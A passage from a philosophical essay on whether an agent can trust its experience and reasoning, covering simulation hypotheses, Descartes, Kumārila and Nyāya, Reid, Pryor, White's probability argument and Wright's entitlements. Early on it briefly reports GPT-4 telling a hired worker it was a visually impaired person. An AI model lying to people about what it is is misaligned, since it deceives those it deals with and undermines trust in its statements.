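Eric Schwitzgebel raises another possibility, a simulation that contains only one city. The city and its people exist, but anyone who leaves disappears and later reappears with false memories of the trip. News from elsewhere is fake. Chalmers replies that this would be harder to build than it sounds. To give someone detailed memories of a week in San Francisco, the simulator needs a detailed model of San Francisco. To fake an hour's video call with a friend in California, it needs something close to a simulation of the friend, who will mention friends of his own. A small simulation therefore tends to grow into a large one. Chalmers admits that this argument is tentative, and he allows at least a one in ten chance that,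 if we are in a simulation, it is a small one.

Schneider is similarly cautious about how likely her scenario is. She thinks that whoever built a simulation of our world would probably be a superintelligent AI, and she points to deception by existing systems, such as GPT-4 telling a worker it had hired that it was a person with poor eyesight. Assuming that we are probably simulated, she thinks the chance that our world is illusory may be less than ten percent, but is too high to dismiss. One lie by an early language model is weak evidence about the motives of an alien superintelligence. Chalmers says we can reasonably hope that a system capable of simulating a universe would have overcome such problems, though he concedes that observation supports Schneider, because our world does seem to be full of misinformation.

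Schneider and Chalmers disagree less than they seem to. Chalmers set out to answer the sceptic who says that we might be wrong about almost everything, and he allows that we could be wrong about a great deal. But an agent can't tell from his argument which of its beliefs are false. If Chalmers is right, the agent can be fairly confident about the chair even in a lifelong simulation, while the truth of its beliefs about the distant past depends on whether the simulator simulated that past.

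### Trust in reasoning

All of these arguments rely on reasoning, so they are only as good as the mind that follows them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains Descartes' worry that his mind might be defective by comparing such a mind to a defective calculator, which casts doubt on every sum it produces, including the easy ones. Descartes can doubt even that two plus three is five without finding an error in it, because he would feel equally certain if his mind were built to get it wrong.

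Chalmers sets this kind of doubt aside when he defends life in a simulation. A simulator might tamper directly with people's reasoning or memory, but he counts this as mind control, not simulation, since someone could also do it in an ordinary world. The distinction is fair, but he also says that doubt about one's own reasoning is particularly hard to defeat. A person under mind control could read his argument, find every step convincing and still be wrong about whether the conclusion follows.

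One could at least test reasoning for consistency. In 1970 Harry Frankfurt suggested that this was Descartes' real aim, and that he wanted to show that reason, properly used, never gives us grounds for distrusting it. Frankfurt first took this to mean that Descartes thought of truth as coherence, but he later withdrew that claim because Descartes plainly says that a true thought is one that matches its object.

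Reason could fail a test like this, so passing it is some evidence that reason is reliable. But like checking the senses against each other, the test can't detect an error that is consistent throughout. Suppose a calculator's maker has swapped the labels 5 and 6, both on the keys and on the display. It gives 2 + 3 as 6, and if you check this by entering 6 − 3, it gives 2, which agrees with the first answer. Every check on the calculator will agree with every other, but anyone who learned their numerals elsewhere will get the wrong answer. They can discover this by counting on their fingers, but someone who doubts reasoning as a whole has no comparable independent check.

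Descartes considered whether a belief he could never doubt might still appear false to God or an angel, and asked why this should bother us. If our conviction is so firm that we could never have a reason to doubt it, he wrote, "we have everything that we could reasonably want." Thomas Lennon objects that a pill might produce the same conviction, and that Descartes wanted truth as well as certainty. Descartes would say that his certainty comes from understanding why something must be so, which a pill that suppressed doubt wouldn't provide. That difference is real, but it could reassure a person only if they could tell understanding from a convincing imitation of it, and they would have to judge this with the same mind whose reliability is in question.

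## Trusting experience until something counts against it

Even if nobody can show that experience is reliable without relying on experience, or on reasoning that is just as open to doubt, an agent might still be right to believe what its experience shows until something counts against it. Philosophers in classical India debated this proposal for centuries, asking whether a cognition is valid by itself or needs something else to establish its validity. A cognition, for them, was a single mental event that presents something as being so, such as seeing a pot or understanding a sentence. "Valid" translates a Sanskrit word that some of them took to mean "true" and others took to mean something closer to "convincing" or "justified".

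### Kumārila's regress

Kumārila Bhaṭṭa, a seventh-century philosopher, belonged to the Mīmāṃsā school, which interpreted the ancient Indian scriptures called the Vedas. He wanted to show that people can reasonably follow the ritual commands in these texts. But he argued mainly about perception, which his Buddhist opponents also accepted as a source of knowledge.

There are four possible positions, according to Shah, in *Indian Logic Part 02*, because validity and invalidity may each be intrinsic to a cognition or depend on something else. Kumārila held that validity is intrinsic and invalidity isn't. False cognitions don't come marked as false, or nobody would act on them, and people do stoop to pick up mother-of-pearl that they have mistaken for silver. His argument about validity is a regress, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kumārila* explains. It goes roughly like this:

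1. Suppose that a cognition is trustworthy only if something else shows that it is.
2. Whatever shows this must be another cognition, such as a second look or an examination of the eyes.
3. By the same supposition, that cognition is trustworthy only if a third one shows that it is, and so on without end.
4. So no cognition is ever trustworthy.

In that case, as Kumārila's commentators liked to say, "the whole world would be blind." An opponent could stop the regress at some later cognition that needs no support, but Kumārila would ask why the first cognition couldn't also do without support. (Alston asked much the same thing about the demand for a prior justified belief.) Kumārila therefore rejects premise 1 of the problem of the criterion, that a source gives knowledge only to someone who already knows it is reliable.

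He wanted the regress to prove that every cognition is trustworthy without support from another, but it proves only that some cognition must be, if any is trustworthy at all. The rival Nyāya school said that only a special kind of cognition can do without support.

### How a cognition loses its validity

Kumārila knew that many cognitions are false. He writes in one verse that a cognition is valid simply because it is a cognition, but that it loses its validity if a later one shows that the object is different or reveals a defect in the cause (translated in McCrea 2018, *Justification, Credibility and Truth*). The robot met the first kind of defeater when it touched empty air and the second when it read the technician's message.

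Keating, in *Kumārila Bhaṭṭa and Pārthasārathi Miśra on First- and Higher-Order Knowing*, gives examples of both. Someone who takes an object for silver and then sees that it isn't silver has a defeater of the first kind. Someone who sees a shell as yellow and then learns that they have an eye disease has one of the second kind. The eleventh-century commentator Pārthasārathi Miśra observed that the second kind takes longer to have its effect, because the person still has to work out that the disease, not the shell, produced the yellow.

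Defeaters are cognitions too, so they can lose their validity in the same way. If the diagnosis turns out to be wrong, the person may again believe that the shell is yellow. Kumārila expected these reversals to stop quickly, with people looking no further after three or four cognitions. McCrea takes this as a rule of thumb, since a fifth cognition could still overturn the fourth.

If a stick looks bent and then feels straight, one could distrust the touch instead of the sight, so we need a reason why the later cognition should defeat the earlier one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reads Kumārila as holding that it does so only if it seems to the person to do so. This is probably a good description of how people change their minds, but it makes defeat depend on noticing a conflict. A patient with anosognosia may watch his paralysed arm lie still and notice nothing wrong, in which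 case, on this account, what he sees does not defeat his belief that he can move it.

Kumārila also thought that people needn't look for defeaters. His commentator Umbeka added that a rational person has no reason to suspect a particular cognition merely because cognitions are sometimes wrong. This is sensible advice about a pot on a table, but a robot that never compares its camera with its bumper will seldom find a conflict, and its beliefs will continue to count as valid only because it hasn't checked them.

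Keating explains that, on this view, a cognition also becomes no more valid when later cognitions agree with it, however many there are. Yet ten independent witnesses who name the same suspect are much better evidence than one, provided each does better than chance. A theory on which a cognition is either valid or not can't express that difference.

### What the commentators meant by "intrinsic"

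Commentaries on this part of Kumārila's work survive from three authors, who disagree about what he meant. McCrea compares their answers to three questions:

| Commentator | What does "from itself" refer to? | Does validity arise or only appear? | What is validity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Umbeka | The cognition's own causes | It arises | Truth |
| Sucarita Miśra | The cognition itself | It arises | The power to convince someone that a thing is so |
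| Pārthasārathi Miśra | The cognition itself | It appears | Truth |

Umbeka holds that the normal causes of seeing produce a true cognition unless something is wrong with them. Pārthasārathi objected that this view cannot explain how a later cognition defeats an earlier one. If someone mistakes mother-of-pearl for silver, the cognition of silver was false from the start, so a later cognition can remove only its appearance of truth. Two modern scholars, John Taber and Dan Arnold, objected that Umbeka's view would require people to examine the causes of their cognitions to find out which were valid. McCrea replies that Umbeka explicitly rejects this and, like the others, lets people accept a cognition until they have a specific reason for doubt.

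Sucarita accepts the consequence that Pārthasārathi wanted to avoid, that the cognition of silver really is valid until another one falsifies it, because he thinks validity is just the power to convince. McCrea argues that this reading fits Kumārila's wording best. But it implies that the lifelong victim of a perfect deceiver would have valid cognitions every day, since nothing would ever falsify them, and their validity would be no evidence of what the world is like.

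Pārthasārathi's version keeps truth as the aim, but people can't tell from a single cognition whether they have reached it. In Keating's example, you seem to see a cat on the sofa. If the cat is there, you may know that it is. But you would have been just as entitled to your belief if you had been looking at a lumpy pillow, so you can't tell from the first look alone that you know.

### Knowing by success

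The ninth-century philosopher Jayanta Bhaṭṭa defended the Nyāya view that a cognition's validity, like its invalidity, depends on something other than the cognition itself. He challenged Kumārila's followers to name one feature that marks a true cognition as true when it first arises. It can't be clarity or the absence of doubt, since false cognitions may have both. It can't be truth itself or freedom from later contradiction either, because nobody can observe these at the time. Shida (2004), in *The Theory of Truth in the Classical Nyaya System*, reports that Jayanta called every new cognition doubtful in this sense, even when the person feels no doubt.

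People act on their experience before they know whether it is valid. A thirsty man who sees what may be water walks over and drinks, and Jayanta holds that his success shows him that the cognition was valid. Buddhist philosophers in the tradition of Dharmakīrti, a contemporary of Kumārila, used a similar test, in which carrying water in a jar confirms that one really saw a jar.

Kumārila's side replied that the man knows he has succeeded only because he seems to taste water, which is another cognition. If the first cognition needed a test, so does this one, and the regress begins again.

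According to Shah, Jayanta replied that this goes against common experience, because nobody who is successfully using a thing doubts that they are doing so. He claimed that such cognitions never occur with illusory objects. His opponents pointed out that people also succeed in dreams, and Jayanta answered that someone who is awake has no doubt that they are awake. But a dreamer may also have no doubt that they are awake. Jayanta has found a cognition that people don't question, but he still needs to show that they are right not to.

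The other objection was that confirmation comes too late. By the time the man has drunk, he has already acted on his cognition and no longer needs to know that it was valid. Shah reports that defenders of the test compared it to the way a farmer sows a few seeds in a bowl and plants the field only if they sprout. Kumārila's side replied that the two sowings are exactly alike, since the farmer makes the first without waiting for confirmation. But farmers run trials because a failed bowl wastes much less seed than a failed field, and that makes the trial worthwhile even if looking at seedlings is no more certain than looking at seeds. Still, the farmer has to trust his eyes when he looks into the bowl, so Kumārila is right that testing begins from something untested.

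An earlier Nyāya author, Uddyotakara, noticed that the test may be circular. People act successfully only if their cognitions are valid, but they can tell that a cognition is valid only from successful action. This is close to the problem of the criterion. He answered by appealing to rebirth, since someone who has lived infinitely many lives never had a first cognition. On his account, a newborn reaches for the breast because doing so succeeded in earlier lives. Shida points out that this doesn't explain how people come to act on false cognitions, which should also have failed them in the past.

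In the tenth century, Vācaspati needed rebirth only to explain why a newborn acts, and perhaps not to explain how anyone knows that a cognition is valid. On his view, people act on unfamiliar cognitions in some doubt and learn from the results. Once they have confirmed enough cognitions of a certain kind, they can infer that the next one is true without first acting on it. This is a track-record argument built from successes. People can use it to learn which kinds of cognition to rely on, provided that they may take their successes at face value.

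### Reid's first principles

In eighteenth-century Scotland, Reid reached a position like Kumārila's. He called a belief a first principle if it neither has nor needs the support of other beliefs. In *Essays on the Intellectual Powers of Man* (1785), he listed twelve first principles about matters of fact. One is that the things we distinctly perceive by our senses really exist and are what we perceive them to be. Another is that the natural faculties by which we tell truth from error "are not fallacious".

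Reid's principle about our faculties contradicts premise 2 of the problem of the criterion. His principle about perception is harder to classify because, as James Van Cleve has pointed out, it can be read in two ways. It may be a single general truth, that whatever we distinctly perceive exists. Or it may mean that each truth we distinctly perceive, such as that a tree is there, is a separate first principle. On the second reading, someone can know that the tree is there without first knowing anything general about perception, so Reid, like Kumārila, rejects premise 1.

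Reid's best argument is against philosophers who trust reason but demand a proof of the senses. In his *Inquiry into the Human Mind* (1764), he answers that the two faculties "came both out of the same shop". If their maker has supplied one faulty article, the other may be faulty too, so there is no good reason to let one judge the other. This argument works against a sceptic who doubts only perception, but not against one who doubts reason as well, and Reid admitted that he had nothing to say to such a person. The sceptic who doubts only perception may also reply that people find errors in their perception more often than in their arithmetic, but this comparison relies on the senses to find the errors.

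Reid added that first principles are beliefs that people everywhere hold from early childhood, can't give up in practice and find absurd to deny. A belief can have all these features and still be false. If a deceiver ran the world and its creatures couldn't help trusting their senses, their trust would have the same features.

### How things seem

The modern versions of default trust say more exactly what experience does. James Pryor defended one in *The Skeptic and the Dogmatist* (2000), and adopted the name that his sceptic would give it. His *dogmatism* holds:

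> When it perceptually seems to you that p, you thereby have justification for believing p, unless you have a defeater. This justification doesn't depend on your having justification for anything else.

If it looks to you as if there is a hand in front of you, you are justified in believing that there is, without first having a reason to think that you aren't dreaming. The belief could still be false.

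Michael Huemer's *phenomenal conservatism* extends this beyond perception:

> If it seems to someone that p, then, unless they have a defeater, they thereby have at least some justification for believing p.

This covers memory, moral intuition and the way that two plus three seems to make five. A seeming is not a belief. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length seem unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, even to someone who has measured them. The measurement is a defeater, so that person isn't justified in believing that the lines are unequal.

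Both principles reject premise 1 and are compatible with premise 2, so both face the problem of easy knowledge.

Huemer argues that critics of phenomenal conservatism refute themselves. They reject it because of how things seem to them, for instance because some objection seems strong, so if seemings don't justify beliefs, their criticism isn't justified. This argument would be decisive if every belief had to rest on a seeming, but an externalist can say that a reliable process of reasoning justifies the criticism and that seemings merely accompany it. In his discussion of Kumārila, Shah makes a similar complaint, that we can say at most that people *believe* a cognition valid until something proves it invalid. People do begin by trusting appearances, but a defender of default trust still has to explain why they are right to do so.

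The main reason to trust experience by default is that requiring a justified belief in its reliability first seems to lead to scepticism, as in the problem of the criterion. Most children and animals also seem to learn from their senses without having any opinion about how reliable those senses are. These are fairly good reasons to reject premise 1, and they apply to any source an agent can't do without.

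### Moore's hands

The standard test of these principles is an argument from *Proof of an External World*, a lecture that the English philosopher G. E. Moore gave to the British Academy in 1939. Moore held up his hands, said that here was one hand and here was another, and concluded that external things exist. He thought this met every condition for a proof, since the premises differed from the conclusion, he knew them to be true, and the conclusion followed from them. He admitted he couldn't prove that he had hands, but denied that knowing something requires being able to prove it.

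Almost everyone who hears this feels that Moore has cheated. To see where, it helps to add the evidence on which he relied:

1. It looks to me as if I have a hand.
2. I have a hand.
3. So an external world exists.

The argument moves straight from one particular belief to the existence of the world, without saying anything about the general reliability of Moore's eyes.

Crispin Wright has argued since the 1980s that justification doesn't carry over from step 2 to step 3, a fault he calls *transmission failure*. In one of his examples, you see a man mark a cross on a piece of paper and put it in a box. You conclude that he has voted, and therefore that an election is taking place. But he might only be rehearsing, so what you saw is evidence of voting only if you already have reason to think an election is taking place. That reason can't come from the vote itself. Similarly, Wright thinks that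 an experience of a hand is evidence of a hand only for someone who already has a right to suppose there is an external world.

Pryor replied in *What's Wrong with Moore's Argument?* (2004) by separating two ways a premise may depend on a conclusion. In the election case, you need justification for the conclusion before you can have any for the premise. In Moore's case, he says, you only need to have no reasons against the conclusion. Evidence that there is no external world would undermine your belief that you have a hand, but it doesn't follow that you need evidence for an external world to be justified in that belief. If dogmatism is true, Moore's experience alone justifies step 2, and step 3 follows from step 2.

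Pryor gives the same explanation for why we feel cheated by Moore's proof and for what seems wrong with circular arguments. The proof can't persuade someone who doubts that there is an external world, but it may still justify the belief of someone who has no such doubt.

Needing a reason for something is different from needing there to be no reason against it, and Wright's election example doesn't settle which applies to perception. We know that people put papers in boxes for many purposes, so we need background information to recognise a vote. It is less clear that a child needs such information to recognise a hand.

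### A deceiver who predicts the experience

Roger White's *Problems for Dogmatism* (2006) uses probability to argue that experience can't be what justifies us in dismissing a deceiver. Suppose I have no hands, and a deceiver is making it look to me as if I have one. Before I look, my credence in this is 0.01. If there is no deceiver, a hand is as likely to be there as not, and I will see one exactly when it is there. The probability of the experience is therefore 1 if there is a deceiver and 0.5 if there isn't. Then I look and see a hand:

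| Possibility | Credence before | Probability of the experience | Credence × probability | Credence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hand and no deceiver | 0.495 | 1 | 0.495 | 0.98 |
| No hand and no deceiver | 0.495 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A deceiver and no hand | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The products add up to 0.505, and dividing each by this sum gives the last column. My credence in a hand has nearly doubled, which supports Moore. But my credence in the deceiver has also nearly doubled, because I would expect this experience if there were a deceiver, and my credence that there is no deceiver has dropped from 0.99 to 0.98.

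The numbers don't matter much. Wherever the deceiver makes the experience E more likely than it would otherwise be, it follows that:

> P(hand | E) ≤ P(no deceiver | E) < P(no deceiver)

The first step holds because, in this set-up, I have a hand only if there is no deceiver. So after looking, I can't be more confident that I have a hand than I already was that there was no deceiver. If I had started with a credence of 0.6 in the deceiver and divided the rest equally as before, the same experience would have left me with a credence of only 0.25 that I have a hand.

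White concludes that I need justification for dismissing the deceiver before I look. That contradicts dogmatism, the view that my experience justifies me in believing there is a hand without my needing justification for anything else. White's conclusion also gives Wright some support, since reasoning from the hand to the absence of a deceiver can't increase my confidence that there isn't one.

The calculation applies to a deceiver who would produce this very experience. It is a weaker objection to Moore's actual conclusion, that there is an external world. If there were no external world, and I had assumed nothing else about the cause of my experiences, I might have expected them to be a jumble. The orderly appearance of a hand could then raise my credence in an external world, just as orderly experience counted against BonJour's simple demon.

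### Replies to White

Nicholas Silins (2007) accepts the part of the objection that says I need a prior justification for dismissing the deceiver and can't get it from Moore's reasoning. But he denies that this prior justification is the source of my justification for believing that I have a hand, since two things can always occur together without one producing the other. His view preserves the claim that experience justifies directly, but it gives up Moore's proof as an answer to the deceiver and leaves the prior justification unexplained. Some philosophers explain it as an entitlement.

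Others question the model. A dogmatist can say that someone with a credence of 0.6 in a deceiver already has a serious doubt, and so isn't a fair test. A better test is someone who has never considered deceivers and has no evidence either way. Ordinary probability requires this person to divide a credence of 1 between "there is a deceiver" and "there isn't", so it can't represent having no opinion. Pryor has suggested models in which the two credences may add up to less than 1.

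Brian Weatherson's *The Bayesian and the Dogmatist* (2007) uses a set of probability functions to represent someone without a settled opinion. Suppose the functions in my set give the deceiver every probability from 0.01 to 0.99. If I update each of them by Bayes' rule, using the same probabilities as before, the range becomes roughly 0.02 to 0.995. Every function now gives the deceiver a higher probability, so allowing for uncertainty doesn't help by itself. Weatherson therefore also lets experience eliminate some of the functions. If seeing a hand eliminates all those that started above 0.05, the range shrinks to between 0.02 and about 0.10, and I can be fairly confident that there is no deceiver.

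This shows that dogmatism is compatible with a precise theory of learning. But the conclusion now depends on the rule that eliminates the functions giving the deceiver hypothesis a high probability, rather than on the prior credence. A rule that eliminated the functions at the other end of the range would be just as easy to write down, and the experience of a hand doesn't determine which rule to use.

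Another reply is that White uses the wrong evidence in his calculation. He updates on "it looks to me as if I have a hand", which is a claim about me. But according to the dogmatist, the experience directly supports the claim that I have a hand, which is about the world. Brian Miller, in *How to Be a Bayesian Dogmatist* (2016), argues that dogmatism and probability theory conflict only given White's assumption about how experience enters the model.

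Suppose that seeing a hand simply raises my credence in the hand from 0.495 to 0.98. This leaves 0.02 for the possibilities without a hand. If these keep their old proportions, my credence in the deceiver falls from 0.01 to 0.02 × 0.01/0.505, or about 0.0004, which is the result Moore's defenders wanted.

But this way of updating, called Jeffrey conditionalisation, has trouble with defeaters. Suppose I learn that I have taken a drug that makes people hallucinate hands. Before I looked, having taken the drug had no bearing on whether I had a hand. Jonathan Weisberg showed in 2009 that under this rule it still has no bearing after I look, so my credence in the hand stays at 0.98. I could avoid this by letting the size of the first jump depend on what I already think about drugs, but then the experience no longer produces the jump by itself. Default trust requires experience to raise my credence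 without relying on prior opinions and also to give way to defeaters, and it is hard to get both from one simple rule.

I think White's result survives these replies in a limited form. An agent that treats how things look as its evidence can't learn from that evidence that no deceiver is producing it. If the agent instead treats the presence of the hand as its evidence, it dismisses the deceiver by assuming that the deceiver didn't produce this experience.

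### Unexamined oracles

Roxanne had no reason to trust her gas gauge, and Pryor's version of default trust doesn't give her one. The needle *looks* to her as if it points to "F", so she is justified in believing that it does. But the tank doesn't look full to her, because she can't see it, so she needs a reason to trust the gauge before she can conclude that the tank is full. Similarly, someone who hears an oracle announce a flood is justified in believing that the oracle announced one, but needs something more to believe that a flood is coming. Pryor's view therefore provides the distinction between eyes and gauges that Bergmann's theory of harmless circularity needed.

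The difference disappears when the oracle is inside the agent. In 1990 Keith Lehrer imagined Mr Truetemp, whose surgeon has secretly implanted a device that measures the temperature and makes him think of the correct figure. He has never checked these thoughts and doesn't know where they come from. Lehrer concluded that Truetemp doesn't know the temperature. But if it strongly seems to Truetemp that it is 40 degrees, and he has no defeater, then under Huemer's principle he has some justification for believing it. He would have just as much justification if the device were broken and produced figures at random.

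Restricting the principle to perception doesn't remove every case of this kind. Peter Markie describes an expert and a novice prospector looking at the same nugget in a pan. It looks like gold to the expert because he has learned to recognise gold, and to the novice because he badly wants it to be gold. It is odd to say that they are equally justified in believing it is gold.

Huemer can answer that normal adults have plenty of defeaters. They know that sudden thoughts about the temperature are usually guesses and that greedy people often mistake other things for gold. This is a good answer for people who have that knowledge. For someone who lacks it, Huemer accepts that good and bad seemings justify belief equally, because it would be unreasonable to believe one and not the other with no way to tell them apart. If we instead required the source to be reliable, only the expert's seemings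 and those produced by the working device would justify belief. But the agent would again face the problem raised by Alston's crystal-ball gazer, since it would be justified if its source is reliable but unable to tell whether it is.

Trusting every source by default does less harm if the sources can contradict each other. Truetemp will eventually see a thermometer, and the novice will learn whether his nugget is gold when he tries to sell it. Default trust does the most harm when a source makes claims that nothing else in the agent's experience could contradict. The Vedas promise heaven to those who perform a certain fire sacrifice, and nobody can return from death to report that it didn't work. Kumārila added that the texts had no author, so they couldn't contain an author's lies or mistakes. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, he needed this separate claim to give the Vedas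 their unique authority. Default trust alone would equally support any other scripture whose promises concern the next life.

Kataoka (2016) explains in *A Critical Edition of the Prāmāṇya Section of Bhaṭṭa Jayanta's Nyāyamañjarī* that Jayanta also accepted the Vedas but thought intrinsic validity was too weak to protect them. Jayanta wanted people to believe scripture because a reliable author, God, had composed it. He argued that a wise person should establish that such teachings are reliable before spending a fortune on a sacrifice, and he proposed starting with medical texts, whose advice people could test in this life.

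## Taking reliability for granted without evidence

If White is right, I need a reason to dismiss the possibility that a deceiver is tricking me before I look at my hand, and I can't get that reason from my senses. Some philosophers conclude that the reason needn't be evidence, because people have a right to take the reliability of their senses for granted.

### What stands fast

The idea comes from notes that Ludwig Wittgenstein wrote in the last year and a half of his life, partly in response to Moore. His editors published them in 1969 as *On Certainty*. Wittgenstein observed that we check a story about Napoleon, but not whether every report about him rests on illusion or forgery. A scientist doing an experiment may doubt many things, but not that the apparatus is in front of her. He compared these certainties to the hinges of a door, which must stay put for the door to turn.

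Wittgenstein thought we have to take some things for granted, and not just because we are too busy to check everything. Someone who doubts her eyesight can have it tested, although she will need her eyes to read the optician's report. Other doubts would leave her with nothing to check them against. In 1950, for example, Wittgenstein was certain that he had never been on the moon. If he had come to doubt this, he would have had to ask how he could have forgotten the trip and how everyone had kept the technology secret. He could then hardly have settled the matter by consulting his memory or his friends.

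On one reading of the notes, a hinge is more like a rule of inquiry than a claim about the world, so it is neither true nor false. Nobody could then know that perception is reliable, and a track-record argument would fail because it would have no claim to establish. Crispin Wright, the philosopher who later did most to develop the idea, suggested something similar about some hinges in 1985. But the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that "sense perception is reliable" looks like a claim that could be true or false. "I have never been on the moon" is false when an astronaut who has walked there says it. "I have a hand" is also true or false, and if it is true, "there are material things" must be true as well, because a hand is a material thing.

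On the other reading, hinges are ordinary claims with an unusual place in inquiry. This reading is easier to believe, but if a hinge can be false, a sceptic can ask what right we have to accept it.

### A right to trust

Wright tried to answer that question in 2004, in the first half of *On Epistemic Entitlement* (Martin Davies wrote the second half). The sceptic shows that we can't get evidence for a hinge without already relying on it, and concludes that we have no justification for accepting it. Wright points out that this follows only if justification always consists in evidence. He grants that we have no evidence for the hinge, but thinks we may still have an entitlement to it.

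Suppose someone counts the books on a shelf and gets 26. They assume that their eyes and memory are working and that no book vanished during the count. They could check any of these assumptions, but each check would rest on further assumptions of the same kind. Wright argues that since nobody could ever finish checking, a person can have good reason to believe there are 26 books without having checked them all.

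He calls something a *presupposition* of an inquiry if doubting it beforehand would rationally commit you to doubting that the inquiry is any good. You are entitled to a presupposition if it meets two conditions:

1. You have no sufficient reason to believe that it is false.
2. Any attempt to justify it would rely on further presuppositions that are no more secure, and so on without end.

The inquiry must also be worth pursuing, either because you can't do without it or because you have something to gain and nothing to lose.

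The entitlement is a right to *trust* the presupposition, not just to act as if it were true. If you have no opinion about whether a tape measure is accurate, you can still cut a board to the length it gives, but you can't rationally believe that the board is that length. So to believe what its camera shows, the robot must trust the camera without reservation.

This is how Wright breaks the circle in the problem of the criterion. He accepts something close to the prior-knowledge requirement, since the robot needs a warrant for trusting its camera before it can learn anything about chairs from the image. But this warrant is an entitlement, so the robot can have it without knowing anything about chairs.

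The robot also needn't know that it has the entitlement. In a sequel, *On Epistemic Entitlement (II)* (2014), Wright compares entitlements to moral rights, which people have even if they have never heard of them. A child who knows nothing about illusions is within her rights to believe what she sees. So far, Wright and the defenders of default trust agree about who is justified, but they differ about what an adult can say when challenged. Suppose you report that a blue jay has landed on the bird feeder, and someone asks whether you take your eyes to be working. You could sensibly answer "Of course," but not "I have no view about that, but I have no reason to doubt it," even though default trust seems to require no more than the second answer.

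Wright's second condition prevents people from claiming an entitlement to just anything. He imagines someone who predicts the winners of horse races by rolling dice. This presupposes that the dice are a good guide, but we can check them by watching the races, and our eyes are more secure than the dice. Similarly, Roxanne could check her gauge with a dipstick, and Mr Truetemp could check his beliefs about the temperature with a thermometer. We have no more secure way to check our senses and memory as a whole. Wright can therefore distinguish eyes from gauges without accepting Huemer's view that every strong seeming justifies belief.

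Wright admits that this kind of entitlement covers my trust that my eyes are working now, but not my trust that there is a material world for them to see. The problem there is that I have no idea how to begin checking, not that the checks would never end. He suggests that we may need another kind of entitlement for the existence of matter and of other minds, but he has only sketched it.

### Why a circular argument adds nothing

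Alston's host tested his eyes by looking out of the window at goldfinches. According to Wright, what the host sees is evidence of a goldfinch only because he is already entitled to trust his eyes, so no number of sightings can give him that entitlement. This is the same transmission failure that Wright found in Moore's proof.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy doubts that Wright has blocked the argument. The host starts with an entitlement, which isn't evidence, so nothing seems to stop him from finishing with evidence that his eyes are reliable, which he didn't have before. Davies called this kind of conversion *alchemy*. Aidan McGlynn, in *On Epistemic Alchemy*, argues that Wright has underestimated the problem. An argument that McGlynn discusses goes like this, with Moore's hand as the example:

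1. Looking at my hand gives me evidence that I have a hand.
2. So it gives me evidence that *either* I have a hand *or* there is a material world.
3. A hand is a material thing, so the claim in step 2 is true in exactly the same circumstances as "there is a material world".
4. So looking at my hand gives me evidence that there is a material world.

Each step is hard to reject, and in 2014 Wright accepted the conclusion. He now allows that Moore gets new evidence for a material world, but says it doesn't justify more confidence than Moore was already entitled to. He compares Moore to a logician who has proved a theorem. A less able colleague then tells her that he has proved it too, which gives her more evidence but no reason to be more confident.

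White's example has the same limit, because even after I look at my hand, my confidence that I have one can't exceed the confidence I already had that there was no deceiver. In probability theory, though, evidence for a claim normally makes the claim more probable. By that standard, what Wright now calls evidence for a material world isn't evidence, so his concession is mostly about words.

I think Wright's explanation of the host's failure is right, but only for arguments that assume the source is accurate. It doesn't apply to checks that could reveal a conflict, such as comparing sight with touch.

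### Rising damp

If everything we believe about the world rests on something we merely trust, our beliefs may be no better than that trust. Wright calls this *leaching* and compares it to damp rising through a building. The objection is that these three claims can't all be true:

- I run a risk in trusting my eyes, because I have no evidence that they work.
- If I run a risk in trusting my eyes, I run a risk in believing what they show me.
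- I know that there is a hand in front of me.

Knowledge is supposed to be safe from the risk of trusting my eyes without evidence that they work. Wright replies that if my eyes do work, I have good evidence that I have a hand, and believing this is not risky. The risk is in my further belief that my evidence is good. So I may know that I have a hand without being able to know that I know it, although I am entitled to claim that I have this knowledge.

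This reply is consistent, but it makes the safety of my belief depend on whether my eyes actually work, and Wright admits I have no independent evidence that they do. Someone who objects to externalism for that reason will have the same objection here.

The reply also doesn't stop doubt about a deceiver from limiting my other credences. If I were entitled to a credence of only 0.6 that there is no deceiver, my credence that I have a hand could never exceed 0.6. Wright therefore needs entitlements to permit high confidence, and in one illustration he supposes that an entitlement supports a credence of 0.95. Neither of his two conditions explains why it should be 0.95 instead of 0.6, since having no reason to think a claim false is not a reason to think it very probably true.

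### Useful to trust, or likely to be true?

Duncan Pritchard made a related objection in 2007. Wright argues that inquiry would stop if we trusted nothing. Pritchard replies that this is a good practical reason to carry on as if our senses were reliable, but no reason to think that they are. Carrie Jenkins agreed, pointing out that when we imagine a deceiving demon, we may still think it sensible to trust our senses and hope for the best, but we worry that our beliefs may not be true.

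They have in mind something like Pascal's wager, the seventeenth-century argument that one should believe in God because the reward is eternal if he exists and little is lost if he doesn't. Even if this is a reason to believe in God, it doesn't make his existence any more likely.

Wright replies that the goal a practical reason serves determines what kind of reason it is. If believing in God would relieve poverty, we would have a *moral* reason to believe. Similarly, if trusting our senses helps us reach the truth, we have an *epistemic* reason to trust them, which is the kind the sceptic asked for.

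Wright saw that this can't be the whole answer. Suppose a demon offers to teach you powerful new methods in mathematics if you can bring yourself to believe Goldbach's conjecture, the unproved claim that every even number above two is the sum of two primes. You would gain many true beliefs, but something would still be wrong with believing the conjecture without a proof. Wright therefore added that a real entitlement must not compromise our standards for belief.

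He argues that trusting our senses passes this test because the standard it seems to violate is incoherent. Nobody could believe only what they have evidence for, since people must take some things for granted before they can treat anything as evidence. He compares regretting this to regretting that not everyone can be at the front of a queue.

This is a good defence against the charge that we are being careless, but I don't think it answers Pritchard's objection. The victim of a perfect deceiver also has no reason to think that their senses mislead them, and can't inquire without trusting something. They have the same entitlement as everyone else, even though nearly all their beliefs about the physical world are false. Wright acknowledges this when he describes the whole project as damage limitation. He says it is meant to show that we can claim knowledge with a good intellectual conscience.

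Graham and Pedersen's *Recent Work on Epistemic Entitlement* discusses Tyler Burge's work alongside Wright's. Burge also uses the word "entitlement", but for a right to rely on perception itself. As Wright understands him, whether we have this right can depend on facts that reflection alone can't settle, such as whether we are lifelong brains in vats. That ties the right more closely to truth, but it has a familiar drawback of externalism, which is that we may be unable to tell by reflection alone whether we have the right.

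### A wager on experience

Wright's reply to Pritchard assumes that trusting our senses is a good way to get true beliefs. One argument for this assumption treats trust as a bet. It comes from Hans Reichenbach, a German philosopher of science, who used it in 1938 to defend predicting the future from the past.

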